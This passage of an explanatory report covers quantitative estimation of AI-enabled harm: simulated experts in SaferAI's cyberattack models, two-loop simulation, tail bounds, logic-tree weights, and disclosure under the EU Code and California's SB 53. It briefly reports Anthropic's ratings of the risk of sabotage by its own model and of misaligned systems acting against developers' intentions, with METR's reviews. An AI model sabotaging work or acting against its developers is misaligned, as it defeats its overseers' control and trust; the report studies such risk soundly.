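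Both models estimated a ransom size below the figure without AI. Lorenz and Fritz traced this to the wording of the instructions, which listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 from those who do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI. The misreading makes an answer 70% too low. SaferAI's largest gap between simulated and human experts was also 70%, but SaferAI did not trace it to a cause, so the match may be a coincidence.

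Lorenz and Fritz also tested how much variety the invented backgrounds add. Answers from two backgrounds on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question before discussion and 0.5 after. Answers from the same background on two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Agreement among five characters played by one model is therefore little evidence that they are right, somewhat as with five earthquake models built from the same database. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement between models, and between characters before discussion, a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread.

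### Lower risk from narrower ranges

In SaferAI's models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by governments. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly a side effect of the experts' narrow ranges.

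The estimates without AI often had wide, lopsided ranges, with a small chance of a very high value. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones. Under the PERT formula, this change can lower the mean even when the best guess rises.

| | Lower limit | Most likely | Upper limit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage without AI | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $237,000 |
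| Damage with AI | $60,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $123,000 |

In this invented case, the most likely damage rises by 20% while the mean falls by 48%. The second row includes no reason to think AI would prevent the most expensive attacks. The person or model that gave the estimate may have left them out.

Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in other scenarios, but increases in the remaining factors usually hid it. The overall increases in those scenarios are therefore probably too small as well. Researchers could address this by asking experts how many times larger or smaller AI makes each quantity, then multiplying the whole original distribution by the answer. The mean could then fall only if an expert expected AI to reduce the quantity.

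### The second loop

The ranges in SaferAI's models describe uncertainty about an average. An expert who gives a range of $100,000 to $1 million for damage is estimating the mean cost of a successful attack. Individual attacks can cost far more or far less, but the models leave out that variation.

Each run therefore draws one value for every factor and multiplies them to get an expected yearly loss. The spread of the results is entirely epistemic. A two-loop simulation would add the aleatory part:

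1. The outer loop draws a value for each uncertain parameter, such as the average number of successful attacks a year.
2. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates many years. Each year has a random number of successful attacks, and each attack has a random cost.
3. The share of simulated years with a loss above each size gives one exceedance curve.
4. The outer loop draws new values and repeats the process, which produces a family of curves like the one Kaplan and Garrick described.

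Suppose the average number of successful attacks per year is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and one in ten costs $91 million, so the average cost is $10 million. A single loop gives an expected yearly loss of either $1 million or $9 million, with a mean of $5 million. Adding the second loop doesn't change the mean, but it lets us estimate the chance of losing more than $90 million in a year, which is about 1% at the lower rate and 9% at the higher rate. The average of the two is about 5%, although no run of the single loop gives a loss above $9 million.

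The missing loop matters most for rare and expensive events, such as an attack that cuts off power to a region. With 1,000 successful attacks a year at the same average cost, high and low costs would largely cancel out, so the yearly total would typically vary by only about 9%. They would cancel out much less if the costs had a very heavy tail.

Murray and colleagues mention two-loop simulation as a possible extension but leave it out for simplicity. A single loop supports only claims about expected damage, although they say their method can support claims about the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount in a year. In the example, a single loop would put the chance of losing more than $10 million at zero.

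Experts asked for an average can also easily overlook the tail, even though the mean includes rare disasters. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the last one costs $1 billion. The mean is about $2 million, but an expert who pictures typical attacks will probably say something close to $1 million. SaferAI acknowledges that its estimates are probably too low if damage has a heavy tail, and recommends modelling the tail separately.

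### Missing paths and linked factors

Some steps in an attack can be carried out by several methods, and the step succeeds if any of them works. If two methods each succeed 20% of the time and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Analysts often add a "leak" term for methods that nobody has listed, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. SaferAI sets this term to zero, though it acknowledges that it has not covered every method. If unlisted methods worked 10% of the time, the step's chance of success would rise to 42%. In an attack with five such steps, the chance that the attack succeeds would more than double, from 0.6% to 1.4%. The omission matters less where experts estimated a step as a whole, because they could take unlisted methods into account.

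Choosing one expert per run captures only some of the dependence between factors. It keeps an expert's generally high or low answers together, but the program still draws each factor independently from that expert's ranges. Attacks that succeed more often should also attract more attackers. Such a link raises the expected loss, as dependence between answers raised the mean in Bates's survey.

A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* thought these links were more important than the detailed steps. If an attack became very profitable, the number of attempts would rise sharply, and if losses grew, defenders would spend more to stop them. SaferAI's models include neither response. The reader suggested giving experts all available information about an AI system and asking them to estimate the total yearly loss directly, since they could then allow for these responses.

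SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more. It could link the factors with a copula, a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. The reader answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total loss, they must disagree about how to combine the pieces, and SaferAI's method hides that disagreement by combining them the same way for every expert. As a logic tree, SaferAI's model has nine branches for the experts' numbers but only one for the model's structure. SaferAI countered that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different kind of attack, so their disagreement would be hard to interpret.

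SaferAI's models overestimate losses by ignoring better defences and assuming that attackers can get around all of an AI company's safeguards, but underestimate them by ignoring rare disasters and unlisted methods. SaferAI has not yet compared the models with records of real incidents, and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. It also accepts that multiplying many separate estimates may lose the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. It hopes to ask experts for the total loss as well, and to use their answers to find where the detailed model is unrealistic.

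## How to report the choices behind an AI harm estimate

Research groups produced the bioterrorism and cyberattack estimates and published their methods. AI companies also have to assess the risks of their own AI models, under rules in the European Union and several American states. Under the European and Californian rules, each company decides how to combine risk models and where to end a distribution's tail.

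### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. For each risk, a company writes scenarios (Measure 2.2), models the risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.3), and estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that specialists do not agree on what it is.

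Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report with its modelling results, its estimates and its reasons for accepting the risk. The report must also explain the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. The Code requires companies to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of when they will build a riskier model, but it has no equally direct requirement for the harm estimate. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

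The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, but a sensible size for that margin depends on which estimate it is applied to. In the four-path tree, the median yearly probability was 1 in 10,000 and the mean was 1 in 490. A company that multiplied the median by ten for safety would get 1 in 1,000, about half the mean.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment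 of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law does not require a probability, an interval or a method.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and relies on government bodies to check it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Officials can check an estimate only if they know which choices produced it. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

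### Verbal labels in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to regular reports on the overall level of risk from its models. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026, covering a small number of catastrophic risks. It expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The company uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with SB 53's much lower threshold in separate documents.

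Anthropic has expressed these overall risks in words. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its risk rating for misaligned AI systems (systems that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities.

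Readers cannot tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. With the four-path tree, an analyst could use the same evidence to call the median "very low" and the mean "low". Lower confidence alone can also raise the mean, because under the lognormal rule a wider interval around the same median gives a higher mean.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from AI systems that automate research. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with the sabotage rating but found several of the claims behind it weak. It was more confident in the rating because people had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. As with the early reactors,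 a short clean record is weak evidence about catastrophes, though it is more informative about smaller incidents.

### Four results from one example

Combining the four-path tree with the truncated power law for deaths shows how much an undisclosed upper bound can change an estimate. Suppose the tree gives the yearly probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 1,000 people, and the death toll follows a power law with a tail index of 0.5. Expected deaths per year are that probability multiplied by the mean toll. The mean toll is 2.8 million if the upper bound is 8 billion deaths and 280,000 if it is 80 million.

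| | Bound of 8 billion | Bound of 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency (1 in 490) | 5,800 deaths a year | 580 deaths a year |
| Median frequency (1 in 10,000) | 280 deaths a year | 28 deaths a year |

The highest result is about 205 times the lowest, although all four use the same models, weights and tail index. Using the median instead of the mean divides the result by about 20, and lowering the bound divides it by 10.

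Only the top row gives expected deaths, because the median barely reflects the path that supplies 97% of the mean. Choosing between the columns is harder. A catastrophe might not be able to kill anywhere near 8 billion people, but the lower bound is based only on the worst war on record, which doesn't limit how many people a future event could kill.

A report that gave only the chance of exceeding a threshold would hide the difference between the columns. At the mean frequency, the yearly chance of more than 1 million deaths is about 1 in 16,000 with the higher bound and 1 in 17,000 with the lower one. Two companies could report nearly the same chance while their estimates of expected deaths differed tenfold.

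A short table can disclose these choices. Here it is for the highest of the four results.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Result | 5,800 expected deaths a year |
| Event and period | A catastrophe that kills at least 1,000 people, in one year |
| Mean or median | Mean frequency, 1 in 490 (the median is 1 in 10,000) |
| Branches and weights | Model A low 0.3, model A high 0.3, model B low 0.2, model B high 0.2 |
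| Pooling rule | Weighted arithmetic mean (a geometric pool gives 1 in 7,900, or 360 deaths a year) |
| Dependence | The toll has the same distribution on every path |
| Distribution family | Power law from 1,000 deaths, tail index 0.5, cut off sharply at the bound |
| Bound and its justification | 8 billion deaths, about the world's population |
| Results under other tails | 580 with a bound of 80 million; 1,400 with a tail index of 0.62; 1,600 with a taper at a scale of 800 million; 11,600 with a cap at 8 billion |
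| Share of the mean above the 95th percentile | 99% of the mean toll comes from the worst 5% of catastrophes |
| Residual branch for unmodelled paths | None |

Readers who disagree with a choice can use these entries to replace it. For example, a reader who would give the last path a weight of 0.1 can calculate that expected deaths fall to about 3,000.

The entry for dependence can matter as much as the bound itself. Suppose the analyst gives a bound of 8 billion a weight of 0.4 and a bound of 80 million a weight of 0.6. If the choice of bound is independent of the choice between models A and B, expected deaths are about 2,700 a year. If model B always uses the higher bound and model A always uses the lower one, the total weight on each bound is the same, but expected deaths are about 5,700 a year because the most dangerous path always has the higher bound.

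### Bands and written assumptions

Many AI developers would object that they cannot justify a weight of 0.3 or a tail index of 0.5. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coarser method, based on techniques from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data on new or rare events to justify precise probabilities. They also record their evidence, reasoning and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers read alongside that record.

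Reporting results in bands removes some false precision, but the bands still depend on the analyst's choices. If each band covers one order of magnitude, the four results fall into three bands, with 28 deaths in the band from 10 to 100, 280 and 580 in the band from 100 to 1,000, and 5,800 in the band from 1,000 to 10,000. Like other ranges, bands also widen when an analyst multiplies them. The severity band depends on whether the analyst uses the mean toll, which is 2.8 million in the example, or the median, which is about 4,000.

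The written assumptions are the more useful part of the proposal. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an entire assessment can fail if an assumption about a system's behaviour or safeguards is false. Outsiders cannot check an assumption that nobody has recorded.

The workshop paper recommends keeping these records up to date and attaching evidence and a confidence level to each assumption, so that whoever maintains the model can see which estimates a new finding undermines. Workshop participants disagreed about how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that new evidence, such as a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should trigger a revision. Updating on a fixed schedule might be too slow, since AI passed the virology test in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey years before most respondents expected.

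### Averaging models or showing them side by side

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives reasons both for averaging the models' results and for comparing them.

Averaging uses every model and produces a single figure that a decision-maker can compare with a cost. The paper cites Bayesian model averaging, in which the analyst weights each model by how likely it is to predict well, given its past performance. In weather forecasting, this has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. But meteorologists can score their models against the weather every day, and models of AI catastrophe can't be scored this way because no such catastrophe has happened. Their weights would come from judgement, like those in an earthquake logic tree, so the success in weather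 forecasting only weakly supports averaging here.

Showing the models side by side reveals which assumptions cause their results to differ. It can also show that a difference does not affect the decision. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safeguards, and one would halve the frequency of catastrophes while the other would cut it by a quarter. Halving the frequency is better in all four cells of the table, so the company can choose without settling the bound. The workshop paper makes the same point about models that give very different losses but rank the interventions in the same order.

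Sometimes the ranking does change. Suppose the alternative to halving the frequency is an emergency plan that would stop any catastrophe from killing more than 80 million people. The table shows the expected deaths each option would prevent per year, using the mean frequency.

| Upper bound without the plan | Halving the frequency | Emergency plan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion deaths | 2,900 | 4,700 |
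| 80 million deaths | 290 | 0 |
| Average, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 1,300 | 1,900 |

The emergency plan does better on average, but the two separate rows show that this depends entirely on the higher bound. Readers can also calculate from those rows that the plan is better whenever the higher bound has a weight above about 0.14. People who can't agree on an exact weight might still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

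Decision-makers therefore need the average, while anyone who wants to challenge their decision needs the separate results. Publishing only the separate results would leave readers to combine them, and many would probably pick the one they already preferred. The kind of estimate needed also depends on its purpose. According to the workshop paper, a company that has to show its system is below a danger threshold may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, but rough estimates may be enough to decide which safeguard to study first.

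### Scenarios that nobody has listed

An average of several models still omits any scenario that all of them leave out. Workshop participants thought that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because each covers only a small selection of scenarios. A lower bound can help an analyst compare the scenarios included, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Some estimates may not even be lower bounds, because a model can overestimate the scenarios it does include. SaferAI's models, for instance, leave out improvements in defence, which could make their estimates too high.

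An analyst can allow for omitted models by adding a residual branch to the logic tree, with a weight for the possibility that none of the listed models is right. This reduces the weight on the other branches. An omitted scenario is an extra way for a catastrophe to happen whichever model is right, so its frequency has to be added to every path. The table applies both corrections to the example, with a bound of 8 billion deaths and the same distribution of tolls throughout.

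| Allowance for omissions | Mean frequency | Median frequency | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 490 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,800 |
| Residual branch with weight 0.05 and a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,700 |
| Residual branch with weight 0.05 and a yearly probability of 1 in 10 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 10,000 | 19,700 |
| Unlisted scenario with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 910 | 8,600 |

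Adding a residual branch for unlisted scenarios can lower the estimate slightly or more than triple it, depending on a probability the analyst has to guess. The unlisted scenario raises the mean by about half but makes the median eleven times higher. The median is therefore not always a stable summary, even though it did not change when reviewers disagreed about the last path. Analysts should report the estimate with and without the residual branch, so that readers can see how much a guess about unknown dangers affects the total.

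Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to replace part of that guess with specific scenarios. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on the past sees just the events that have happened, which they call the Lucretius problem. Their process moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one:

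1. A team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including its causes and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine the results for many scenarios into summary figures, and the teams start again.

The proposal is modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. It is weaker evidence for the whole proposal, because the exercise didn't ask insurers to estimate the probability of the attack.

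Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the random number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the losses are independent of the number of catastrophes, the expected yearly loss equals the yearly frequency times the mean loss, as in the joined example. Underwriters must therefore also choose a tail. In one simple version of the model, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With a mean of 2.8 million deaths, an exponential distribution makes a toll above 100 million practically impossible, while the example's power law gives it a chance of about 1 in 360 per catastrophe.

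They recommend that the writers and the underwriters work independently. This seems sensible, since people who have spent weeks making a story convincing may start to overestimate its probability. Estimating a scenario's probability can also reduce an exaggerated fear, because a vague danger may look much less likely once someone has to spell out each step. But detail also narrows a scenario. A bomb at one street corner in Atlanta is far less likely than a similar bomb somewhere in the country, so adding up the probabilities of a few detailed stories would miss most of the risk. Each story has to represent a wider class of events, and the underwriters need to know how wide that class is.

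Successive rounds could also help analysts set the residual. Suppose the first round finds scenarios with a combined yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and the second adds 1 in 5,000. If each further round adds a fifth as much as the one before, all the later rounds would add only about 1 in 20,000. This extrapolation would still miss scenarios that no team would ever think of. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

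### The costs of disclosure

A table full of weights and probabilities can look like the result of measurement. Zanetti had the same worry about turning earthquake experts' verbal opinions into exact weights. Some workshop participants doubted that complex models are worth building when data are scarce, because fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The number of possible pairwise links between parameters also grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten, and most current models assume that the parameters are independent. Rounding the figures helps, as does printing the results of other choices beside the main one. Replacing the numbers with "very low" also avoids false precision, but it makes the claim impossible to check.

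Publishing some details could help an attacker. From a complete model of a biological attack, an attacker might learn which step is hardest and how much AI would help with it. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings while trusted technical bodies see detailed scenarios and parameter values. METR's access to Anthropic's non-public material is an existing example. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe and justify what they remove.

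Most of the disclosure table would not need redaction. The pooling rule, the tail index, the upper bound and the share of the mean above the 95th percentile contain no information about how to build a weapon. The branches might contain some, so a company could publish their weights under neutral names such as "model A" and show only reviewers what each branch contains. The public could then see how much the result depends on one branch, but would have to trust the reviewers about whether its weight is reasonable.

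Companies also have reasons to prefer vague language. A company that publishes an estimate of 5,800 deaths a year can expect hostile headlines and perhaps lawsuits, which it might avoid by writing "low" instead. The workshop paper suggests legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. SB 53 already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The exemption protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but it might also protect a company that sincerely prefers the median and the lower bound and reports only the estimate of 28.

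Many readers will want one number, whatever else the company publishes. The Lewis report criticised the charts in the 1975 reactor study's summary, where the uncertainty appeared only in the notes. A company can put the main alternative in the same sentence as the headline figure, as in "about 5,800 expected deaths a year, or 580 if no catastrophe can kill more than 80 million people". A journalist can quote the whole sentence, and a reader who wants to know why the bound matters so much can turn to the table.
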